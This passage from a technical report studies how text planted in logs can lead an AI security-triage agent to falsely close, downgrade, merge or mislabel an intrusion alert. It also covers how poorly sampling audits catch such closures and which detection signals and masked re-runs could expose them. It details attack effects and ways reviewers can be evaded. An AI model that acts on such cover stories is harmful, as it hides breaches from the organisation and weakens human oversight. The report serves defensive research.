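If the agent changes the severity from high to low, the case stays open and the record doesn't show the work as finished, but the response can be much slower. Splunk's default time limits are 60 minutes for high severity, 720 for medium and 1,440 for low. Under those limits, the export case would be due at 03:40 if it stayed high, but at 02:40 the next day if it were low.

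The same limits apply to approvals. If an analyst asks for permission to disable the engineer's account while the manager is asleep, Splunk escalates the request after an hour at high severity, but only after a day at low severity.

A downgrade can also reset a case's deadline if the deadline is based on priority, because Google's *Set the SLA* says that such deadlines reset whenever the priority changes. An agent that downgraded a case shortly before its deadline would restart the timer with a longer limit. Google keeps the earlier timer's history in its reports, so a manager who looked there could see what had happened.

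Whether a downgrade prevents a page depends on when the SOC pages its staff. If it pages them as soon as a high-severity alert appears, a downgrade six minutes later is too late to stop the page. If it waits for the agent's assessment, the downgrade could mean that nobody is paged.

Timing also matters in Cortex. According to Palo Alto Networks, security alerts of medium severity or higher automatically qualify for grouping into cases. Lowering the severity after a case exists doesn't remove the case, but a low rating assigned before grouping could keep the alert from becoming a case automatically.

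A SOC that can't investigate every case presumably skips the low-severity ones first, so whether a person reviews a downgraded case depends on the team's workload. If the team never reaches the bottom of its queue, a downgrade has much the same effect as a closure. The downgrade is easier to reverse, though, because the case's tasks are still in place and an analyst only has to change one field.

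Once the agent has overridden an incident's severity in Defender, a later alert, such as one for a second high-severity export, may not automatically raise it.

### Merging the case into another

Suppose the engineer's team carried out real maintenance that evening. It triggered a harmless alert, and the resulting case, "Planned database maintenance", is still open. If the agent merges the export case into this one, the export alert still exists, but it may now be listed under the maintenance case's title and owner.

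An analyst who recognises the maintenance may then close the whole case as expected activity, which in Defender would also resolve the export alert. The agent's merge would have led the analyst to make this mistake.

Some merges are partly irreversible. Palo Alto Networks' *Merge a case* warns that Cortex permanently deletes the case it merges into another. The deleted case's context data is lost too, even if the corresponding fields in the surviving case are empty. The surviving case keeps its owner if it has one, but Cortex adds the deleted case's owner, contributors and watchers to the surviving case, so anyone already following the export can still see it. If the score comes from rules, Cortex recalculates it using both cases, which might draw attention to the merged case.

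Defender gives an attacker less control over the result of a merge. It closes one incident, removes it from the portal and redirects its links to the other. Defender selects which incident remains, even when a user requests the merge, so the harmless alert could end up inside the export incident instead. It also does not merge two incidents if one is closed, if they have different owners or if their classifications differ. Microsoft says users can remove these obstacles and then merge the incidents manually, and an agent with sufficient editing rights might be able to do the same.

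StrangeBee's *Merge Cases* describes a safer design. The merged case combines both titles, takes the higher severity, belongs to whoever merged the cases, and returns to the status "New" whatever the original statuses were. Under these rules, merging the export case into the routine maintenance case would make the maintenance case look more urgent.

Merged incidents can be harder to trace when a company copies incidents into a separate ticketing system. Microsoft has observed that most organisations with such a system copy only the incidents and leave the alerts in Sentinel. In Sentinel's data feed, an incident that has been merged into another is closed, has no alerts and is tagged "redirected". The link to the surviving incident is in a separate field. If the ticketing system ignores that field, an analyst sees an empty, closed ticket with no sign of where the export alert went.

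Alerts from an attack can also end up in a harmless case without anyone manipulating the agent. Google can add an alert to an open case if just one entity, such as a user name, matches within a time window of up to 24 hours. ServiceNow's *Defining filter and aggregation criteria* describes a similar option for adding Sentinel incidents to an open ServiceNow case. If an intruder uses the engineer's account, the resulting alerts might therefore be added by chance to the case about her earlier maintenance. If the SOC has also chosen Microsoft's option to send only one email per incident, it may get no email when an alert is added to an existing incident.

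Defender lets analysts move an alert to another incident or a new one, so an analyst who notices a bad merge can separate the export again. But they have to read the individual alerts to notice it, because the case's title won't reveal it.

### Recording a false reason

The agent could leave the status and severity unchanged and write only that the on-call engineer exported the records as part of an approved emergency fix. An analyst who opens the case in the morning can still check this claim, but a busy one may treat it as the result of a completed investigation. In tests by Pandey and Bhujang, imitating the system's own format distorted summaries far more often than it produced a benign label. An agent that is hard to trick into a false verdict may therefore still write a misleading note.

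Other AI tools won't necessarily correct a false closure note. ServiceNow's *Generate closure notes for a security incident with Now Assist* says that Now Assist writes the close code and closure notes only when those fields are blank. If the triage agent has already filled them in, the false explanation stays until someone replaces it. ServiceNow's closing form also has an option to turn the post-incident review into a draft knowledge base article, so a false reason that reached the review could end up in the SOC's reference material.

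Some AI systems reuse old cases by design, which makes a false note more likely to become a precedent. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) describes a system that recommends a resolution code, such as "False Positive" or "External Attack–Successful". For each new incident, the system retrieves the most similar past cases and adds them to the model's prompt.

The evaluation has the same weakness because it uses the codes and notes that analysts wrote on closed tickets as the correct answers. If those tickets included the false closure, the test would reward the model for repeating the mistake.

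### Which change does the most damage?

| Change | What an analyst can still see | How to undo it | How long it can delay the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Nothing in the open queue, but the record is searchable | Reopen the case; some products don't restart its tasks | Until another alert or evidence from outside the SOC |
| Severity downgrade | An open case, lower in the queue | Change one field | 23 extra hours under Splunk's defaults, or longer if nobody handles minor cases |
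| Merge | The alert, possibly under an unrelated title | Move the alert out; Cortex can't restore the deleted case's data | Until someone reads the alerts individually |
| False note | The case and its evidence, with a wrong explanation | Correct the note and every copy of it | Not at all if the reader checks it, otherwise indefinitely |

For a single intrusion, a false closure is probably the worst change, because nothing prompts anyone to look at the case again. A false merge is nearly as bad if somebody soon closes the surviving case. The changes can also occur together. A false closure normally includes a false note, and if an analyst reopens the case without removing the note, the cause of the mistake remains.

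These delays are inferred from product documentation, because published tests mostly cover verdicts and summaries. There seem to be no published figures for how often planted text makes an agent merge two cases or lower the severity field of a real one. The closest figure is the downgrade rate in Pandey and Bhujang's labelling tests, which stayed below 8%. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent must reject unsafe guidance from a collaborator before closing a work item, but it is about customer support.

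### How one false closure can lead to more

Security products also learn from dispositions. Microsoft says that classifying incidents helps Defender improve its detections. Cortex XSIAM compares new incidents with those resolved as true or false positives and adjusts how it handles and scores them, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Resolution reasons for incidents and alerts* (2024). If the agent marked the export as a false positive, the next export might get a lower score. Neither company says how much a single disposition matters, and one wrong disposition among thousands of correct ones may have little effect.

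A direct rule can do more harm. Someone resolving a case in Cortex can also create an exclusion, which hides future alerts that match it. An exclusion based on the engineer's name and the export command would hide the intruder's second attempt without any further decision by the agent.

According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), researchers still lack an auditable way to feed investigation results back into detection without letting attackers create blind spots.

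*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system that learns from analysts' decisions in a large company's SOC. A language model repeatedly rewrites the triage agent's instructions, using 100 past alerts that analysts dismissed or escalated. A new version passes only if it escalates every alert that the analysts escalated. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on the analysts' labels being correct. If the set includes a real attack labelled "dismiss", the system treats escalating it as an error and tries to remove that behaviour.

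A few wrong labels could matter because the sets contain so few attacks. In the set about stolen password hashes, only 8 of the 100 alerts were threats, so one false dismissal would have removed an eighth of the examples the agent must catch. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. Their system limits the damage by building each new set from recent records, so old mistakes drop out. It also checks a sample of the alerts the agent closed and rewrites the instructions if it finds a missed attack.

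In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) tested the effect of false labels by training two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on 1,000 invented alerts plus about 100 attacks by a user called Alice, with the attacks all falsely labelled as benign. Both models then dismissed every attack by Alice in a separate test. Without the false labels, Llama dismissed 20% of those attacks and Qwen 71%, which means much of Qwen's failure had another cause.

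The experiment shows that false labels can create a blind spot for one user, but a SOC is unlikely to have 100 false closures for the same engineer. The alerts were also very simple and identical in structure. It is unclear how few false closures would be enough to create a blind spot in a working SOC.

An attacker might need to make fewer changes if the agent has a memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models an attack in which the attacker changes only something the agent reads during one task. The agent can then save that text to memory when it finishes the task and retrieve it in later ones.

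### When does the legal clock start?

A false closure can also delay the deadline for reporting a breach. If the customer table contains personal data about people in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) probably applies. As adopted in 2016, it requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours.

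The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, considers a company "aware" once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate briefly before that point. At 02:40, it has only a suspicious export, and the false closure ends the investigation before anyone becomes certain. If a ransom note arrives six weeks later, the 72 hours may not start until then, and customers will have gone six weeks without a warning.

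This doesn't necessarily protect the company. The Board expects companies to investigate possible breaches promptly, so a regulator could ask why the company closed an alert about its customer table after six minutes. The company could explain that its AI agent relied on a comment in the command line, but the regulator may not find that very persuasive.

Under a rule that the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. A false closure can delay the discovery, and therefore the decision and the disclosure.

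## Are induced closures harder to find than honest mistakes?

A random check of closed cases is less likely to find an induced closure than an honest mistake, mainly because induced closures are rarer. An agent can make dozens of honest mistakes a month, but an attacker may need only one false closure. The attacker can also target alerts that reviewers rarely check and supply the explanation reviewers expect to see. However, an induced closure leaves evidence that an honest mistake usually doesn't, such as the planted text. A SOC that searches for this evidence could do much better than a random check.

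### What a random check finds

Suppose a SOC closed N alerts last month, k of them falsely. Reviewers reinvestigate n of the N, chosen at random. Assume for now that they recognise every false closure they check.

The first false closure escapes if it is among the N − n closures that nobody reviews, which has a probability of (N − n)/N. If it does escape, N − 1 closures remain and N − n − 1 of them are unreviewed, so the next false closure escapes with a probability of (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying these fractions for all k false closures gives the chance that every one escapes. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

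1 − [(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)]

When k is small compared with N, this is close to 1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

If a month has 10,000 closures, 50 of them honest mistakes, and reviewers check 200, they have a 63.7% chance of catching at least one mistake. An agent would make 50 such mistakes if it received 125 attack alerts and missed 40% of them, the lowest miss rate among the five common designs in ALERT-BENCH. If the month instead contains a single induced closure and no other mistakes, the chance of catching it is 200 in 10,000, or 2%.

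*On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) gives a simple estimate of the number of reviews sufficient for 95% confidence: N × (1 − e^(−3/k)). The table applies this formula to the same month.

| False closures in the month | Chance that 200 reviews catch at least one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | about 9,500 |
| 5 | 10% | about 4,500 |
| 10 | 18% | about 2,600 |
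| 50 | 64% | about 580 |

To be reasonably sure of finding a single false closure, the SOC would have to repeat nearly all of the agent's work.

In *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest developed a similar calculation for checking elections, where sampling works much better. Changing an election result usually takes many miscounted precincts, so an audit can ignore fraud too small to change the outcome. A SOC can't ignore even one false closure, because it may hide a serious intrusion.

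Each honest mistake also has only a 2% chance of being sampled, so on average the review misses 49 of the 50. But honest mistakes tend to resemble each other. If reviewers find that the agent searched the wrong time period and so dismissed a scan, they can look for other closures with the same fault. That search may find many of the other honest mistakes, but it probably won't find an induced closure with a different cause.

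Repeating the review every month helps much more with honest mistakes than with induced closures. If there are 50 honest mistakes a month, the SOC has a 95% chance of finding at least one within three months. If an attacker induces one closure a month, the SOC needs 35 months to have a better than 50% chance of finding any.

Reviewers won't recognise every false closure either. If a cover story convinces half the reviewers who read it, the 2% falls to 1%.

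### Why the error rate barely moves

A SOC might also track the share of reviewed closures that turn out to be wrong and investigate when it rises. The usual tool is a p chart, which plots the share of defective items in each sample, with a centre line at the average and a control limit on either side. IBM's *p Chart* explains that the limits reflect the variation expected from common causes alone. They lie three standard errors from the average by default, according to *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, a guide to charting software.

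With 50 honest mistakes in 10,000 closures, the average error rate is 0.5%. For samples of 200, the standard error is the square root of 0.005 × 0.995/200, or about 0.5 percentage points. The chart's upper limit is three standard errors above the average, or about 2%, so it signals a problem only if reviewers find at least four false closures in one month's sample.

They would normally expect to find 1.00. One induced closure raises this to 1.02, and raises the chance of a signal from about 1.7% to about 1.9%. The attacker would have to induce roughly 130 closures in one month before the chart had a 50% chance of signalling.

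A chart of the error rate can still reveal a faulty model update that adds hundreds of mistakes, but a stable rate is very weak evidence that nobody is manipulating the agent.

### How auditors separate error from fraud

Financial auditors face a similar problem, because a wrong figure in a company's accounts may be an honest mistake or a deception. The revised fraud standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

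The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) distinguishes fraud from error by whether the underlying action was intentional. Auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error because the people responsible may forge documents, leave out transactions or lie to the auditor. According to the standard, checks that work well for errors may not work for fraud.

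After an honest mistake, the agent's resolution note often conflicts with the evidence or goes beyond it. For example, the agent may write that an address is harmless when it merely found no records of that address. A reviewer who compares the note with the logs has a fair chance of noticing. After an induced closure, this comparison may reveal nothing, because the attacker wrote the part of the log that the agent relied on. In the stolen-session case, for example, the note and the log agree.

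ISA 240 says that collusion can make false evidence seem persuasive. If two employees tell an auditor the same lie, each appears to confirm the other. An attacker may be able to produce a similar effect alone by putting a ticket number in a command line and then opening the ticket with the same stolen account.

The comparison has limits. ISA 240 covers outsiders, including those who break into a company's computers, but it is particularly concerned with managers, who can often override a company's controls. Most intruders have less power than that. The standard is also a set of professional rules, so it doesn't include measured rates for how often auditors miss fraud and error. The Financial Reporting Council is more cautious about the difference in the UK version, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 240 (Revised May 2021)* (2025), where it writes that the risk of missing fraud "may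 be higher" than the risk of missing error.

### Attackers who know where reviewers look

The calculation for random checks assumes that every closure has the same chance of review. Many SOCs would instead concentrate their reviews on serious alerts. This is sensible for honest mistakes, which don't shift to other types of alert in response to what reviewers check, but an attacker can choose a method that raises a type of alert the reviewers skip.

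Researchers study this choice as an audit game. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, model a defender who can inspect only some of the places where a violation might occur. The defender first sets the probability of inspecting each one. The attacker learns these probabilities and then picks the target with the highest expected gain. If the chance of inspection is p, the attacker's expected gain is:

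p × (gain if inspected − punishment) + (1 − p) × (gain if not inspected)

Their main example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without a good reason. Punishment matters a great deal there, since a 2% chance of being caught and dismissed may deter a nurse. The same chance of being caught probably won't deter an anonymous intruder in another country, who would lose little more than access to the network.

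A follow-up paper, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), adds several inspectors who can each check only some targets. SOCs have this problem too, because a reviewer who specialises in email may be unable to judge a closure about a cloud database.

*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to queues of alerts. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff opened electronic medical records about 1.8 million times on a typical workday, which raised more than 30,000 alerts. In the paper's model, the chance of catching a violation is roughly the fraction of alerts of its type that auditors check, so a violator can hide among a common type of false alarm. The proposed defence has auditors check alert types in a random order and limits the time they spend on each.

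*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest test. It ran recorded network traffic through Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, and simulated an attacker who knew the defender's policy for checking alerts. The policy that followed Suricata's built-in priorities did worst. Spreading the checks evenly across alert types did significantly better, and a randomised policy learned by software cut the remaining losses by about half.

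Their data show that a fixed order can fail badly. In one setting, the defender could check 1,000 alerts in each half-hour. The two top-priority alert types produced about 48,000 false alarms in that time, so the defender never got to the other types. Four of the seven attacks raised no alerts of those two types, so an attacker who chose one of those four went undetected.

Randomising helps less when an attack leaves only one closure. Suppose the 10,000 closures consist of 2,000 from serious alert types and 8,000 from routine ones. An attacker gains 100 points by hiding an attack among the serious alerts and 95 by hiding it among the routine ones, but nothing if a reviewer checks that closure. If 200 reviews are spread evenly, the attacker can expect 98 points by choosing a serious type. If all 200 go to serious alerts, the attacker switches to a routine type and gets 95. Even the best split,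 with 119 reviews for serious alerts and 81 for routine ones, leaves the attacker with 94 because there are so few reviews.

The defender gained more in Tong and colleagues' test partly because each attack raised between 6 and about 2,300 alerts, and checking any one of them was enough to catch the attack. The number of alerts matters in a SOC too. If an intrusion raises six alerts and the agent falsely closes each one separately, a random check of 2% of closed alerts has an 11% chance of including at least one of them.

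These games favour the attacker by giving them full knowledge of the review policy, which an outside intruder may not have. An intruder also can't always choose the alert type, because copying a whole customer table will probably raise a particular alert however they do it. But the games favour the defender by assuming that checking an attack exposes it. Yan and colleagues also consider it almost impossible for attackers to manipulate the pattern of alerts to fool the audit. Neither assumption is safe when the attacker can write a cover story into the alert itself.

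A cover story can also exploit what reviewers expect from past cases. If most nighttime database exports are emergency fixes, an intruder who claims to be making one gives the reviewer the expected explanation. An intruder with a stolen account may also be able to find the usual explanations in the SOC's team documents.

Unpredictable checks are still worthwhile, since they take little effort. ISA 240 requires auditors to vary their checks because people who know the normal procedure can hide fraud more easily. It suggests visiting sites unannounced and testing balances that would usually be too small to matter. A SOC could similarly reserve some reviews for the alert types it considers least important.

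A language model shouldn't choose the sample, though. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) tested models that had to inspect one of four servers at random while an attacker watched for patterns. If the inspections were random, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time. The models' choices were so uneven that the attacker could succeed 96.6% of the time in one case and 99.9% in another. An ordinary random-number generator avoids this problem.

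### Traces that honest mistakes lack

An attacker has to show an agent something to manipulate it, so induced closures differ from honest mistakes in ways a SOC can look for.

| | Honest mistake | Induced closure |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Often many, depending on how many attacks occur | As few as one |
| Where it occurs | Where the model or its data is weak | Partly where the attacker chooses |
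| Recorded reason | The agent's own misreading of the evidence | Often a claim that the attacker supplied |
| Attacker's text | Absent, or present without affecting the verdict | Present, and it changed the verdict |
| Verdict without that text | Usually still a closure | Usually an escalation |
| Repetition | The same kind of attack or the same gap in the data | The same claim, possibly in unrelated attacks |
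| If reviewers change their focus | Stays where it was | May move elsewhere |

The planted text is the most direct trace, because the SOC's systems usually store it before the agent reads it. An intruder who has taken over an employee's account may not be able to delete it from the SIEM. To use this trace, the SOC has to keep the original fields for at least as long as an intrusion might go unnoticed. It also needs a record of exactly what the agent read, since a later search may return more events than the agent saw. If the text was in a ticket or a team document, the SOC needs the version the agent read, because the attacker may have edited it since.

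Even with complete records, text in an attacker-writable field doesn't prove manipulation, because it may be honest or may have had no effect. A SOC also needs evidence that the verdict depended on the text, which it can look for by repeating the decision without the attacker-writable fields (a masked re-run).

This comparison is valid only if the SOC recreates the original conditions, including the model version, the instructions and background such as the on-call rota. This may be impossible if the vendor has withdrawn the model. If the model's verdicts vary by chance, as Gemini 4's did in Canale's tests, the SOC also needs several runs with and without the text. Masking the text can also hide the main evidence of the attack, as blanking the command line would in the stolen-session case.

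Repetition helps detection only if the attacker reuses a claim and someone compares the closures. A company may see a cover story once, while a vendor with hundreds of customers may see it 50 times if its contracts let it compare its customers' data. An attacker can also use a language model to reword the story for each victim. Matching exact phrases would miss these versions, although the basic excuse might stay the same.

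These traces are especially useful because software can look for them in every closure. Suppose a test flags 80% of induced closures and 1% of all others. In the example month, it would flag about 100 harmless or honestly mistaken closures and have an 80% chance of flagging the induced one. Reviewers could check every flagged closure with about half of their 200 reviews. If they recognised the induced closure on sight, they would have an 80% chance of finding it, compared with 2% from random checks. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of closures, reviewers could check only 200 of about 500, but their chance would still be 32%. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured such a test in a working SOC, but even a mediocre test would be far better than random checks.

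### Where the two kinds blur

Some cover stories would fool a careful person. Suppose the intruder uses the engineer's account to open an emergency ticket, and a manager approves it without asking questions. An analyst who looks up the ticket will find that somebody else approved the work in advance. The closure is still induced, but the agent has made no mistake that a good analyst would have avoided. Phoning the engineer would help in this case, though using a better model might not.

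Attackers also disguise their work without thinking about AI. An intruder may give a malicious program the name of a well-known backup tool so that administrators overlook it. If the name also leads the agent to close the alert, the closure counts as induced. A SOC can sometimes establish that a name or comment had this effect, but it may never learn whom the attacker hoped to fool. Auditors accept a similar limit. Under ISA 240, they deal with suspected fraud without deciding whether it legally occurred.

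In other cases the planted text is only part of the cause. Suppose repeated runs show that the agent closes a certain alert 30% of the time without the text and 80% of the time with it. At least five in eight of the closures with the text wouldn't have happened without it. The SOC can therefore measure how much the text raises the risk of closure, but nobody can tell whether it caused a particular one.

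Clusters are even easier to misread, because a model's honest mistakes repeat too. In ALERT-BENCH, for example, one WordPress scan accounted for most of the attack alerts that every agent design missed.

Retraining a model can also produce new clusters of false closures without an attacker. Canale trained a small model on some types of attack and tested it on 83 alerts from types it had never seen. It wrongly closed 36% of them. After further training with rewards for correct verdicts, the figure rose in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. A SOC that installed such an update might suddenly see many false closures of one kind of attack and suspect a campaign.

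Finding the same claim in closures of unrelated attacks is better evidence of manipulation, because a weakness in the model wouldn't put identical words into different logs. But a company's own maintenance script may add the same comment on hundreds of machines, so the SOC would have to find out who wrote the comment before counting the repetition as such evidence.

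## Which audit signals expose an induced closure?

The most useful signals show whether the reason for a closure came from text an attacker could write, whether another system confirms it, and whether the agent would have closed the case without it. Signals such as a merge between unrelated cases can also expose a suspicious change, but honest mistakes trigger them just as readily. Researchers have tested parts of this approach in simulations and on other kinds of agents, but apparently not in a working SOC.

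### Where the closing reason came from

In the stolen-session case, the agent closed an alert about a database export because of an "approved emergency fix", but the only source for the approval was the intruder's command line. To find such closures, a SOC needs the resolution note, the events the agent relied on and a list of the fields an outsider can write to. Software can then split the note into claims and look for the source of each.

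The rule should flag a closure when any claim that excuses the activity has no source outside the attacker's control. A rule that required every claim to come from an attacker-writable field would miss this closure, because the engineer's role and her place on the rota came from staff records.

For cloud logs, the list of fields can start from Manivannan and Alharthi's distinction between values the provider generates and values it copies from the client. wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* extends this distinction to other sources, treating web server logs, fetched web pages and database results as open to outsiders, and source code as safe. But an intruder with a developer's account can change source code, so the list also has to include whatever a stolen account could edit, such as tickets and team documents.

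This signal will fire on many correct closures, because honest engineers also explain their actions in command lines. It fires on an honest mistake only if the agent relied on such text. Odd text alone is weak evidence of an attack. In June 2026, the owner of wal.sh found an instruction addressed to a language model in a web server log, in a part of the web address that the site ignores, and concluded that it wasn't an attack. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a detector for manipulated agents, similarly distinguishes attempted injections from successful ones, and legitimate text that looks suspicious from attacks.

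An attacker can avoid the signal by moving the claim somewhere the SOC trusts, such as a ticket opened from the stolen account, so the SOC also has to check whether the claim is true. Software can extract any ticket number, approver or maintenance period from the note and the logs, then query the change and ticket systems. It should flag the closure unless the ticket existed before the activity, someone other than the account's owner approved it, and it covers the machine and action involved. These checks need the ticket's edit history as well as its current text.

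Canale quotes six of the cover stories that got attacks closed in the simulated company. Three cite a ticket number, and a fourth cites a standard procedure and a message to the security team, so a SOC could have checked those four. The other two only imitate the names of routine checks, so they contain nothing to verify in a ticket system. Six examples are too few to show how common each type is, but they suggest that checking cited records would catch many cover stories and that an attacker could evade this check by being vaguer.

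The ticket check should fire on few honest mistakes, since most don't involve a claim of approval. It will also fire on honest work when an engineer fixes an outage before filing the ticket. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving triage agents access to change and maintenance records, but they haven't tested this.

Shared wording is easier to check. If the note repeats a phrase from a raw log field, the agent may have copied the attacker's explanation. Software can compare every run of five or so words in the note with the fields an attacker can write to, ignoring names and file paths, but this misses paraphrases. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) describes a tool that compares meaning instead. It turns passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then treats the parts of the input most similar to a sentence as that sentence's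 source. The tool traces instructions, so it is unknown how well it would trace cover stories.

A good note also quotes the log, so checking for shared wording will flag many legitimate closures unless the software gives more weight to words that excuse the activity, such as "approved" or "routine". The signal disappears if the agent can't write freely, as in the strictest defence that Pandey and Bhujang tested, where the model had to choose from prepared sentences.

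### How much the agent checked

A SOC can count how many of the agent's searches returned records before the agent closed a case. The log has to show which searches failed and which ran but found nothing. ALERT-BENCH does this by keeping the server's error message for each rejected query.

In that benchmark, about 18% of the closures that followed no successful search were wrong, and the figures imply an error rate of about 9% when at least one search had found something. Closures without a successful search were therefore about twice as likely to be wrong, but no attacker induced any of these errors. It isn't clear whether induced closures follow fewer searches. A convincing excuse might make the agent stop early, or the agent might look up true details that support the excuse, as it did in the stolen-session example. An attacker can also choose a busy account, where almost any search returns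 something.

Missing citations are a related signal. If the agent must list the events behind its verdict, software can flag closures that list none. But a closure with citations can still be wrong. In Canale's tests, both models closed many real attacks, even though most of the events they cited for real attacks belonged to the attack itself. A better test is whether the agent supports the innocent explanation with evidence from outside the suspicious activity.

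An agent's account of its own reasons can also be wrong. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found that planted instructions can mislead a model into citing the wrong text. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a manipulated agent may invent a justification afterwards. Reviewers can use citations to decide where to look, but a SOC has to find out separately what changed the verdict.

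### Odd changes and later alerts

The signals for merges and downgrades follow from how case systems work, and their hit rates are unknown.

To check a merge, software compares the users, devices, network addresses and times of the two cases and flags the merge if they have nothing in common. It needs copies of both cases from before the merge, because some products delete one of them. The check will also flag careless merges that no attacker induced, and it may miss a skilled attacker. In the example, the intruder uses the engineer's account and the agent merges the export into a case about her own maintenance that evening, so the cases share a user and are within hours of each other. Requiring a common network address as well would flag this merge, but it would also flag legitimate merges where someone had moved from the office to home.

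For a downgrade, software checks what was added to the case between the previous severity rating and the new one. It flags the downgrade if nothing was added, or if all the additions came from fields an attacker can write to. Many honest downgrades will also be flagged, because an agent can study the same alert more closely and correctly decide that the detection rule overrated it. An attacker can avoid the flag by causing some harmless activity shortly before the agent decides, so that the case gains a new record.

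New alerts after a closure are better evidence that something was wrong, but they don't show whether the closure was induced or an honest mistake. The SOC keeps watching the same user, device and address, for example for a week, and flags the old closure if more alerts appear than usual. An intruder can avoid this check by switching accounts or waiting long enough.

The result depends on linking alerts correctly. Manivannan and Alharthi group cloud activity by identity, credential, network address and resource, using only values the provider generates. Grouping by credential alone would make one intruder with several temporary credentials look like several people, and using only the address could combine strangers on the same network. When Canale removed the inventory that links people to devices, false alarms in one detector rose by 64%, partly because a person and their laptop became separate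 entities.

A closure also deserves a second look from the SOC if it comes soon after several malicious verdicts on the same account. Canale points out that repeatedly probing the model is noisy, because most failed attempts end in a malicious verdict. This check would have helped with flash-lite, where 9 of the attacker's 15 successes came after at least one failure, but not with Gemini 4, where all four successes came on the first attempt.

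The identity behind a change is the least revealing signal of an induced closure, because the agent makes the change from its own account with its normal permissions. The same is true when the agent makes an honest mistake. Recording the identity mainly rules out other explanations, such as an intruder closing the case with an analyst's stolen password or a second agent requesting the closure. To tell these apart, a SOC has to give each agent its own account and record who or what asked for the change.

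### How a masked re-run works

The most direct test of whether planted text caused a closure is a masked re-run, which repeats the decision without that text. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues for this kind of evidence in general. Someone who only reads the transcript of a finished run can't tell what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it.

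For a triage agent, the test could go as follows:

1. Restore the model version, settings, instructions, alert and search results that the agent had when it reached its verdict.
2. Repeat the verdict several times with nothing changed.
3. Repeat it with a harmless part of the input replaced by neutral text of the same length, as a placebo.
4. Repeat it with the attacker-writable text removed or neutralised.
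5. Compare how often the agent closes the case in each version.

If the agent closes the export case in 10 of 10 unchanged runs and 9 of 10 placebo runs, but only 2 of 10 masked runs, the planted text almost certainly influenced the verdict. If it also closes the case in 9 of 10 masked runs, the text probably made little difference, and the closure is more likely an ordinary mistake or a correct decision.

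The re-run mustn't change anything in the real case. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence for agents in general, does re-runs safely by storing the results of each tool call and reusing them, so the agent doesn't search live systems. The model can propose actions, but the software doesn't carry them out.

#### What to mask

Deleting the whole command line would remove the evidence of the export along with the excuse, so the agent might close the case again and the manipulation would go unnoticed. Deletion can also lead the agent to keep the case open, if it treats the missing field as suspicious.

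It is better to remove only the words that explain the activity and keep the part of the command that executes. He and colleagues rewrite untrusted text instead of deleting it. One rewrite turns commands to the reader into neutral descriptions. Another weakens reasons, changing a statement that a payment is required into a report that the text claims the payment is relevant. A SOC could similarly replace the intruder's comment with a sentence reporting that the command line claims an approved fix, so the agent would still see the claim but not as an established fact. However, another language model does the rewriting, and it could be manipulated too.

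AttriGuard, the defence built on these rewrites, stopped every standard attack in its paper's tests and processed about twice as much text as an unprotected agent. But it doesn't cover tasks where the user lets untrusted content fully determine whether the agent takes the action the attacker wants, and triage seems close to that. If the operator asks the agent to close a case when the logs look harmless, an attacker who makes them look harmless can get the case closed through an action the operator allows.

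*MELON* (2025) instead masks the user's task and keeps the data, on the theory that an agent that still takes the same action must be following the data. This method is suited to detecting planted orders, but a cover story gives no order, so it would probably have no effect once the task was gone.

#### Whether to repeat the searches

Small differences early in an investigation can grow until two runs are no longer comparable, so He and colleagues keep the agent's earlier actions fixed and repeat only the next decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem. Repeating an early step also changes every step after it, so a step unrelated to the failure can appear to have caused it.

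A triage re-run that reuses the agent's original searches also repeats their omissions. If the cover story persuaded the agent not to check whether the session was active from another address, the re-run won't check either. A SOC could first re-run only the final verdict step, then re-run the whole investigation for the most important cases, using the SIEM's records as they stood at the time.

A SOC that re-runs a case also has to check that the restored conditions match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state at 24 points in runs of a simulated task, restored each one five times and continued with a fixed program instead of a language model. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed at random, and in 20 of the 24 when 20% failed. The saved state had left out the position in the random-number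 sequence that decided which calls would fail, and restoring that position removed every difference. A SOC should therefore compare its unchanged re-runs with the original verdict as well as with one another.

### Why one re-run isn't enough

About 10% of verdicts changed without cause in Canale's paired tests. At that rate, a SOC that masked the text in 10,000 closures and repeated each decision once could expect about 1,000 changed verdicts, even if no attacker had influenced any of the closures.

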